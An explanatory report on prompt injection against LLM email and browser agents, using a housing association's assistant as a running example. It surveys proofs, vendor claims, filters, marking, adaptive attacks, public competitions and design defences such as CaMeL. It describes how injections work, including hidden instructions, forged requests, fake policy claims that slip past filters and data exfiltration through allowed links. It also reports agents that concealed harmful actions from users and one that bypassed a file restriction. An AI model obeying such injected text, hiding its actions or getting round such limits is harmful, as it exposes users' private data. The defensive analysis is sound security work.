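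The method also assumes that the application knows in advance which tokens are instructions. Zverev and colleagues tested only single exchanges, where this is easy. It is harder when an agent reads a web page and then writes itself a plan, because the page's text influences the plan. Two categories, instructions and data, may also be too few. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) traces indirect injection to the lack of an enforced boundary between the parts of an agent's context, and notes that a model may mistake an attacker's text for any other part. A stranger's email and a genuine tenancy record are both data, so ASIDE's rotation would not separate them.

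### What the impossibility proofs assume

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, set out to turn the NCSC's kind of argument into a theorem. They first ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If both kinds are equally common, even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

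*P* = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of representation have the same distribution to 1 when they don't overlap at all. The error is therefore zero only if there is no overlap. At the embedding stage there obviously is some, because both kinds of text use words such as "the" and "write". For the deeper layers the overlap is an assumption, though measurements on one Llama model give it some support. Their second step is that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can reword or encode a message in endlessly many ways. Good behaviour on the examples can't guarantee good behaviour on all the rest.

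The paper is right about that, but its conclusion that perfect prevention is impossible doesn't follow, because a model without a guarantee might still behave correctly on inputs that nobody has tested. The property it proves things about is also an odd stand-in for security. It requires the model's decisions about tools and memory to depend on what untrusted text means and not on how the writer encoded it, so an assistant that forwarded the tenancy records whenever any email asked, in whatever wording, would meet the requirement.

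Pant and colleagues say the theorem does not apply to systems that enforce a separation by other means, such as an outside program that decides which tools may run, and they count ASIDE among the exceptions. Injections still work on ASIDE models, so being exempt from the theorem is not enough to make a model safe.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a "wrapper" that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. They prove that a continuous wrapper, meaning one that rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, cannot both leave safe prompts unchanged and make every dangerous prompt safe. Suppose a series of safe prompts approaches a prompt that lies exactly on the threshold of danger. The wrapper leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave the threshold prompt unchanged, even though that prompt isn't strictly safe.

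A computer has checked this proof, but the proof applies only under certain assumptions. It treats prompts as points in a connected space, where one can move smoothly between any two, whereas real text changes one character at a time. Under a companion result for finite sets of prompts, a wrapper that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. The basic theorem guarantees only a borderline prompt. To show that some prompts stay clearly dangerous, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition on how steeply the danger rises. They also say that the theorem doesn't cover filters that reject prompts instead of rewriting them, so it doesn't apply if the housing association quarantines suspicious mail.

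*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that runs much faster than the model can't reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of sealing a message quickly so that opening it takes a fixed amount of computation. An attacker seals a harmful instruction in a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open it, but the filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

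This result assumes that such puzzles exist, as many cryptographers believe. It also shows only that some LLMs are impossible to filter, and Ball and colleagues admit that the one they construct is contrived. They consider harmful prompts in general, not just injection. Still, any vendor that has to screen a lot of mail would be drawn to the arrangement they attack, in which the filter uses much less compute than the model it protects. The result wouldn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but then someone would have to make sure that nobody could fool the filter.

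### When the user wants the email's instructions followed

A more basic objection to copying the SQL fix is that an email often needs to change what an assistant does, whereas a tenant's reference number never needs to change what a query does. Wallace and colleagues noted in 2024 that a model that never followed instructions in low-ranking text would be safe from injection but much less useful. For example, if a user asks for a match score and a web page contains an instruction to click a link for it, the user wants the agent to follow that instruction.

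*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The email makes a claim that may be true and contains no hidden command. A defence that stops such emails from having any influence will also block refunds that really were approved.

The housing association would face this problem every day. A tenant writes that she has moved and asks for her letters to go to a new address, and the officer has told the assistant to handle such requests. A violent former partner could send the same message in her name. Separating instructions from data wouldn't help, since the officer's own instruction is to do what the emails ask.

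Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof that starts with two situations that look identical to the agent, one with a genuine request and one with a forgery. Whatever its policy, the agent must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore falls for the forgery with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so neither a more intelligent model nor a human clerk could reduce both without further evidence, such as a call to the phone number already on the tenant's file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that such pairs will always exist, because that depends on what the agent can check.

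### What OpenAI and Anthropic expect

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a built-in agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an internal test in which a malicious email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested. OpenAI fixed that weakness, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and called deterministic guarantees against it "challenging".

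By the following March, OpenAI had developed the comparison in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It observes that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving things away, and that catching them can be as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a human could, though not always at an acceptable cost. It recommends limiting what a successful attack can do.

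The human standard is reasonable in one way, since nobody expects an employee to be impossible to fool. But a con artist has to win over each employee separately, while a text that works on one copy of a model may work on every copy, and even on a competitor's model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took emails written to deceive Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to three models from OpenAI and Google. The emails worked on each model between 63% and 93% of the time.

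When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent was immune. It hopes for agents that can do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk", but even that would be a weaker guarantee than a parameterised query provides.

Willison (2025) is more pessimistic than the developers. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, he repeated his expectation that the whole idea of a browser extension that acts for its user is "fatally flawed". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more optimistic than the developers, and reports that attacks on Anthropic's later model succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 2%. The result also depended on two safeguards around the model, one that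 scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time.

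## How far do training, filters and marking reduce the risk?

Developers can filter out suspicious text, mark which text is data, or train a model to ignore instructions in data. These defences stop most attacks that reuse known tricks, but do much worse against an *adaptive attack*, one designed or adjusted to beat the particular defence. In many published tests, only a few attempts in a hundred now succeed against the leading models. However, an attacker who can send one email can usually send a thousand, so some attempts may still succeed.

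### Who can use each defence

Training a model to resist injection, as in OpenAI's work on ranking instructions, changes the model's parameters, so usually only the company that made it can do this. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore address their advice on training to developers and vendors. They suggest training the model on artificially generated attacks and favouring inputs where its predictions are least certain. The housing association can only choose a product whose model has been trained well.

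A filter, or detector, is a separate program that classifies text as safe or suspicious. The crudest kind looks for phrases on a list. Most others are small language models trained on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. A filter can check the email before the main model reads it, or the reply afterwards. Adding one doesn't require access to the main model, so both a vendor and an association that builds its own assistant can do it. An association that has bought a finished product can switch on whatever filter the vendor offers, or perhaps screen the mail before it reaches the inbox.

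The code that assembles the prompt marks untrusted text by changing its appearance, and the standing instructions explain to the model what the change means. Only the vendor can add marking to a bought assistant, but an association that builds on a model's API can add it in an afternoon, which is much of the appeal.

### Microsoft's marking experiments

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested three kinds of marking in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In *delimiting*, the developer puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything between the two. *Datamarking* puts a symbol between the words, so a tenant's message becomes `The^kitchen^tap^is^dripping`. *Encoding* converts the whole message into a code such as base64, so "dripping tap" becomes `ZHJpcHBpbmcgdGFw`. A capable model can read base64,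 so it can still summarise the message, but none of the untrusted text looks like the developer's.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword, and measured the *attack success rate*, here the share of documents that got the model to comply. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, a warning in the standing instructions barely changed the rate of around 60%, and delimiters cut it by about half. When the task was to summarise the document, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the document, 8% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

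Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, though GPT-4 still performed well, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiters because an attacker who learned which symbol the application used could insert it to make the marked section appear to end early.

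These results were promising for a defence that takes only a few lines of code, but the test was easy. Every attack was a variation on the same request for a keyword, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get round the marking. The models tested date from 2023.

Marking may also work for a different reason than Microsoft supposed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. Google's researchers found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, which made the model less likely to act on it. They expected it to do poorly against attacks in some languages. If they are right, marking helps more by disrupting the attacker's text than by showing the model where that text came from, and an attacker can look for wording that still works with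 the markers inserted.

### When attackers adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did look for such wording. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against a fixed list of old attacks, or with general attack software that took no account of the defence.

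Nasr and colleagues attacked the injection defences mainly with an automated search. An LLM suggests variations on an injected text, a program tries each one on the defended system and scores how close it came to succeeding, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. For some defences they instead trained the attacking LLM, rewarding it for texts that worked. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

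Microsoft's marking method did badly against the search. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks for agents, the search succeeded against marking more than 95% of the time, while fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The figures were the same for "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defences.

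Training did no better. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, and the search raised that to 96%. Attacks on StruQ, an earlier training method, worked in every case the team tried, often by imitating the developer's standing instructions. Nasr and colleagues think training is more promising when new attacks are continually created against the model as it learns, because that has worked for image classifiers. OpenAI trained the model in *IH-Challenge* this way. It failed against adaptive attackers one time in eight, which is high for an assistant with access to tenancy records but far lower than 96%.

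Three of four filters, including Google's commercial product, Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The successful texts often looked like routine office instructions. One claimed that company policy required any calendar change to be logged by deleting a certain file. In the housing association's case, a line in an email might claim that the new complaints procedure requires staff to attach the full tenancy record to every reply. A filter strict enough to catch that would also block a lot of legitimate email.

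Two other defences depended on a secret. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an innocuous request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call, the instruction presumably came from the data rather than the user. The search got past MELON 76% of the time when the team didn't know how it worked. Once they knew, they added a line telling any system that was only summarising the file to disregard the rest, and succeeded 95% of the time. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of attack. The team got past it in every case.

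Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was, so they gave themselves a lot of computing power. Their percentages are mostly shares of test cases in which the attacker eventually found a text that worked, so the 95% figure for marked prompts isn't the chance that a stranger's email would beat one. In the tests on filters, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing to the housing association can't. But three of the four filters aren't proprietary, so an attacker could practise on a copy, and anyone who can subscribe to the association's product could practise on that.

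### Large public competitions

Competitions come closer to measuring how often individual attempts succeed, because the organisers record failed attempts too. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and got them to break a rule more than 62,000 times. Attacks through third-party content succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. For a selected subset of the attacks, the success rate against most models approached 100% within ten queries.

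Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition on indirect injection only. Gray Swan, a security company, ran it with several large AI developers. The American and British governments' AI testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, also took part and received the full set of attacks. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks for any urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

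The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates include only attacks that the model also concealed, so they understate the risk where mentioning the action in a summary doesn't undo the harm, such as when an assistant sends a tenant's address to a violent former partner. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The most resistant models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried it out in 1% to 3%.

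In other ways the test was harsher than real life. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit for attacks limited to one turn.

The competition is also the best public evidence that a developer's training matters. A model's general ability explained little of how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The researchers attributed the differences mostly to how each developer trains its models. They later reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, and 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro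 but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may come from the choice of attacks, since some were developed against the older model and none against the newer one.

### What the developers report

Developers now publish injection results in *system cards*, the reports on abilities and safety tests that accompany new models. The table gives results for four models released in 2026.

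| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
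| GPT-5.6 Sol (August results) | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | About 0.05% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Direct attacks | 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's card, and the Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the GPT-5.6 result and adds that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the shares of attacks that GPT-6 Sol resisted, 99.99% and 97.13%. The table subtracts each from 100% to show the share that succeeded.

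The scores in the table are a poor basis for ranking the models, such as placing GPT-6 Sol (2.87%) behind Fable 5 (0.41%). Opus 4.6 alone scores both 0% and 78.6%, depending on what the agent is doing and how many attempts the attacker gets. The companies also use different attackers, sometimes test with safeguards and sometimes without, and choose which tests to report.

The meaning of a success rate depends on what it is a share of. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of attempts, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 of them would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 200 attempts, the attacker's chance after all 200 is 0.41%. The 2025 competition's overall success rate is 12.7%, but its 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of its 1.8 million attempts, so the organisers evidently divided by something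 smaller than the number of attempts.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the coding test, adaptive attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, about five times as often as against Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models therefore seem to resist injection better. But indirect attacks still succeed more often than direct ones in OpenAI's figures, as they did in the 2025 competition, and the housing association's assistant is exposed to them whenever it opens a stranger's email.

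Figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and by 11 November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, less than three months after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer should ask which version the vendor runs, look up the results for that version, and check again when the version changes.

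### From one attempt to a thousand

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

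If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once after 139 emails, which cost next to nothing to send. If a better model cuts the success rate tenfold, the attacker needs roughly ten times as many emails for the same chance. That improvement is worthwhile, but an attacker can send the extra emails with a script.

Here *k* counts only malicious emails. Dziemian and colleagues warn that low attack success rates still matter when agents process thousands of outside inputs a day, but this is true only if enough of those inputs are attacks. The housing association may receive a thousand emails a week and still go months without receiving an injection.

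Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can err in either direction. It overestimates the risk when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of an assistant's tasks can't be attacked at all and attempts on the other half succeed 1% of the time. Using the average rate of 0.5%, the formula gives a 99% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen task, but the real chance is about 50%. Something like this probably happened with Opus 4.6. Attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, their chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 24th, but it had reached only 78.6% by the 200th. An attacker who sends the same useless text a thousand times also gains much less than the formula implies.

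The success rate per attempt understates the risk when attackers learn from earlier successes. In the 2026 competition, many participants' attacks were variations on ones that had already worked. In 63 nearly identical attacks, participants told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again. So an attacker may need hundreds of tries to find the first text that works on such a model, but that text then has perhaps an even chance of working again in the next email.

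An attacker can also search for a working attack somewhere else. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Someone could practise on their own account with one company's model and send the housing association only the finished text. The association would then see one attempt and could learn very little about the danger from the 0.5% figure.

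The same caution applies to combining defences. If a filter misses one attack in ten and the model follows one in twenty, multiplying the rates suggests that one attack in 200 will succeed. That holds only if attacks that get past the filter are no more likely than others to work on the model. An adaptive attacker looks for texts that do both, and Nasr and colleagues found such texts even when the defender combined several filters. In the Opus 4.6 test, the added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

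### Should a deployer add a filter?

In their May 2026 guidance on agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend filters for prompt injection, along with "semantic analysis", which looks at a text's meaning as well as its words. They say strong controls on input can "partially mitigate" many common risks. This advice is mostly for developers and vendors. In the section for vendors and operators, they recommend several layers of guardrails, from simple rules to specialised machine-learning filters.

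David C warns against blocking "known bad" content, such as any email with the phrase "ignore previous instructions", because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. His warning is consistent with the joint guidance, which his own agency helped to write, because he objects to lists of phrases and the agencies recommend filters that analyse meaning. Neither he nor the agencies claim that a filter will stop every attack. The agencies also recommend "deny lists", by which they probably mean lists of forbidden actions rather than phrases, since they mention them beside safety policies for APIs. A list of actions can be complete because an assistant has a limited number of tools.

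Nasr and colleagues broke four filters that had all learned from examples, so David C's warning applies to more advanced filters too. They still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. At the housing association, such an attacker might copy a well-known injection from a website into an email about a tap. The agencies also recommend cleaning up input before the model reads it. For instance, the assistant could discard any text an officer couldn't see, which would remove the white-on-white lines regardless of their content. An attacker could then put the instruction in the visible part of the email, though an officer might notice it there.

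A filter will stop some legitimate mail. If the association received 300 emails a day and its filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would hold back three tenants' messages a day, and one of them might be reporting a smell of gas. Tenants' emails are also full of instructions, such as a request to delete an old phone number, so a filter trained on other kinds of text may wrongly flag more than 1%. The association would do better to send flagged mail to an officer than to delete it.

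David C advises being wary of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and preferring vendors who understand how their product reduces it. Such a vendor should be able to tell the association whether the people who tested the filter knew how it worked, and how many attempts they had.

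## Can the design of the application keep an injection from doing harm?

Developers can design an application so that the model can do little damage even if it obeys a malicious email. David C prefers this approach. He wants designers to assume that attackers can confuse the model, and to focus on *deterministic safeguards*, which are limits that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. In published tests, the strictest designs stop nearly all attacks, but they also make assistants slower and less useful, and they can't ensure that a summary of a stranger's email is true.

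### Reducing the model's privileges to the sender's

David C recommends a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A member of the public can't search the tenancy database, so an assistant processing a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search it either.

The housing association could apply the rule with a few lines of code. Before the model sees an email, the application looks up the sender's address in the tenancy records. If it finds a match, it makes only that tenant's record available while the model processes the email. Hidden text can still cause the model to request the records for a whole block of flats, but the lookup tool won't return them. This is a strict form of *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

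The rule depends on knowing who wrote the text, and people can forge a sender's address unless the mail system checks it. It also becomes very restrictive when text from several people shares a context window. If an officer's request and emails from *n* senders are all there, the model should keep only the privileges that everyone has in common:

*P* = *P*(officer) ∩ *P*(sender 1) ∩ … ∩ *P*(sender *n*)

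For forty tenants, that is almost nothing. An assistant that only summarises the morning's mail needs no more, but one that replies to emails would have to start a new context window for each one.

### Removing one of three dangerous abilities

The design rule that follows from Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is to remove one of the three. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this rule to cover sabotage. Within one session, an agent may do at most two of these things: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable check.

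The housing association could accept mail only from trusted senders, but then tenants couldn't use the inbox. It could disconnect the tenancy records and let the assistant answer only general questions, such as how to report a repair. The third option, which keeps most of the benefit, is to let the assistant read both the mail and the records but send a reply only if the recipient is trusted or an officer has approved it.

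The choice can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web without private data, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the agent may already have read an injection by then.

Willison points out that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. In June 2026 OpenAI began giving ordinary ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

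Developers often limit outbound traffic to a list of approved web addresses, but attackers have found gaps in several of these lists. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork could contact only listed sites, but the list included Anthropic's API. In January 2026 the security company Prompt Armor showed that an injection could supply the attacker's API key and make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account. That July, Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the Claude chat app's ability to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's website offered links letter by letter, and Claude followed them to spell out the user's name, home city and employer.

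Both attacks stayed within the rules that the code enforced, but those rules allowed more than their designers realised. Anthropic fixed the second problem by stopping Claude from following such links, which closed that route no matter how an attacker words the request.

A limit on one tool may also fail if another tool can do the same job. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity did not open certain protected files. When it received an injected instruction to collect passwords from one, its Gemini model found it could read the file with a general-purpose command instead. A *sandbox* is meant to prevent this by running the agent's code in a separate environment with only the connections it needs. This is essential for an agent that writes and runs programs, but it would do less to protect the housing association, whose assistant can cause harm with just the lookup and email tools it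 is supposed to have.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build an agent so that untrusted input can't trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models, so each pattern restricts what the agent can do.

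The *action-selector* pattern is the most restrictive. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. An officer could type "send this tenant the repairs form", and the model would choose the right form. The model never reads the inbox, so nothing there could steer it, but it couldn't summarise an email either.

With *context minimisation*, the application deletes text from the context window that is no longer needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and injects an instruction to offer a large discount. The application has the model turn the request into a database query, then removes the customer's words before the model writes the answer. The model can't follow the instruction when it writes the quote, though the injection may still have influenced the query.

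Under *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and can't add to the list afterwards. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says but can't make the assistant send another one. *Code-then-execute* replaces the list with a small program, so the plan can include conditions and calls to other models.

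Fixing an assistant's plan in advance doesn't prevent harm if the tools in the plan can be misused. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection might still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

The *map-reduce* pattern processes each document in a separate model call and restricts what each call may return, for instance to "urgent" or "not urgent". Ordinary code or another model then combines the answers. A malicious email can therefore affect only the answer about that email. This would solve part of the housing association's problem with its morning overview. The hidden lines in the message about the tap couldn't suppress another tenant's report of a gas smell, because a separate call would process that report. The officer would get a sorted list instead of a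 written overview.

Willison (2023) introduced the *dual LLM* pattern in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model without tools. The application stores the quarantined model's answers under labels such as `$VAR`, and the privileged model can pass a label to a tool without seeing the answer itself.

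Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant could use plans or two models with little loss, because the contents of an untrusted email should rarely affect which actions the assistant chooses. That is plausible for their examples, such as telling colleagues about a holiday. It is less so when a housing officer asks the assistant to deal with the morning's requests, since the right action depends on what each tenant wants. A plan for this task would have to list the permitted responses in advance and leave anything unexpected to the officer.

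### Running the malicious email through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, identifies a gap in the dual LLM pattern. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make that model return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

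Their system, CaMeL, short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning", closes the gap by tracking where each value came from. It has three parts:

- A *planning model* receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
- A *quarantined model* extracts information from untrusted text and returns it in a format that the program specifies.
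- An *interpreter*, made of ordinary code, runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call.

Willison (2025) called CaMeL the first prompt injection mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees (*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*).

Suppose a housing officer opens the email about the dripping tap and asks the assistant to tell the sender when and where the plumber is coming. The planning model might write this:

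```
email = get_open_email()
ref = quarantined_llm("Find the tenancy reference",
                      email, output=TenancyRef)
record = look_up_tenancy(ref)
body = quarantined_llm("Write a reply with the address and visit date",
                       [email, record.address, record.next_visit])
send_email(to=email.sender, body=body)
```

The hidden lines in the email instruct the assistant to collect the records for a block of flats and send them to an outside address. The planning model never receives those lines, and its program contains only one lookup and one reply. The quarantined model does receive them and may well try to follow them, but the attack fails because that model has no tools and can return only a tenancy reference when the program requests one.

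A cleverer attacker would leave the program's steps unchanged and alter the data they use. For example, a violent former partner might know a woman's tenancy reference but not her new address. He sends a message about a tap, with hidden text that makes the quarantined model return her reference. The program then looks up her record and puts her address in its reply to him.

The interpreter can stop this because it has marked `ref` as coming from a stranger's email. A policy could say that a reference taken from an email may open only the record registered to the sender's address, and the interpreter would then refuse the lookup. Without that policy, another might stop the attack at the last line. The reply contains information from the woman's record, which only she and the staff may read, and the recipient is someone else. The interpreter can refuse to send the reply or ask the officer to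 approve it.

This technique is called *information-flow control*. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, distinguishes two things that it tracks. *Confidentiality* is about where sensitive data may go, and *integrity* is about which actions untrustworthy data may influence. In a simple version, each value carries a set of labels, with *S* for secret and *U* for untrusted. A value computed from *x* and *y* gets the labels of both:

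*L*(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = *L*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*y*)

The stranger's email is labelled {*U*} and the tenancy record {*S*}, so a reply based on both is labelled {*U*, *S*}. A ban on sending anything labelled *S* would also stop the association from telling a genuine tenant when the plumber was coming. CaMeL therefore also tracks who may read each piece of data.

### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee in two parts. First, the agent can make only sequences of tool calls that its plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the plan the agent follows but can't add a new one. Second, the interpreter enforces the security policy on every tool call. Neither part depends on the wording of the attack, so an attacker gains nothing by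 repeatedly rewording an email that asks for a forbidden action.

An agent designed this way completes fewer tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 simulated banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policy checks. They also ran the tasks with injected attacks.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
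|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The split between planning and reading stopped most attacks even without policies. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that the plan would normally never contain. The policies stopped the rest but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. Because the test had only 16 tasks, the percentages are uncertain by more than 20 points either way. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a similar pattern, with CaMeL blocking 99.3% of attacks but completing only 31% of tasks.

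Some of those lost tasks were unsafe, such as paying whatever a file says, and a policy should block them. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which lets the planning model mark certain untrusted values as acceptable before the agent reads them. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by changing a file that the user had told the agent to pay from. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison is somewhat tilted in its favor, but the results suggest that a careful developer can recover much of the lost usefulness by allowing specific exceptions.

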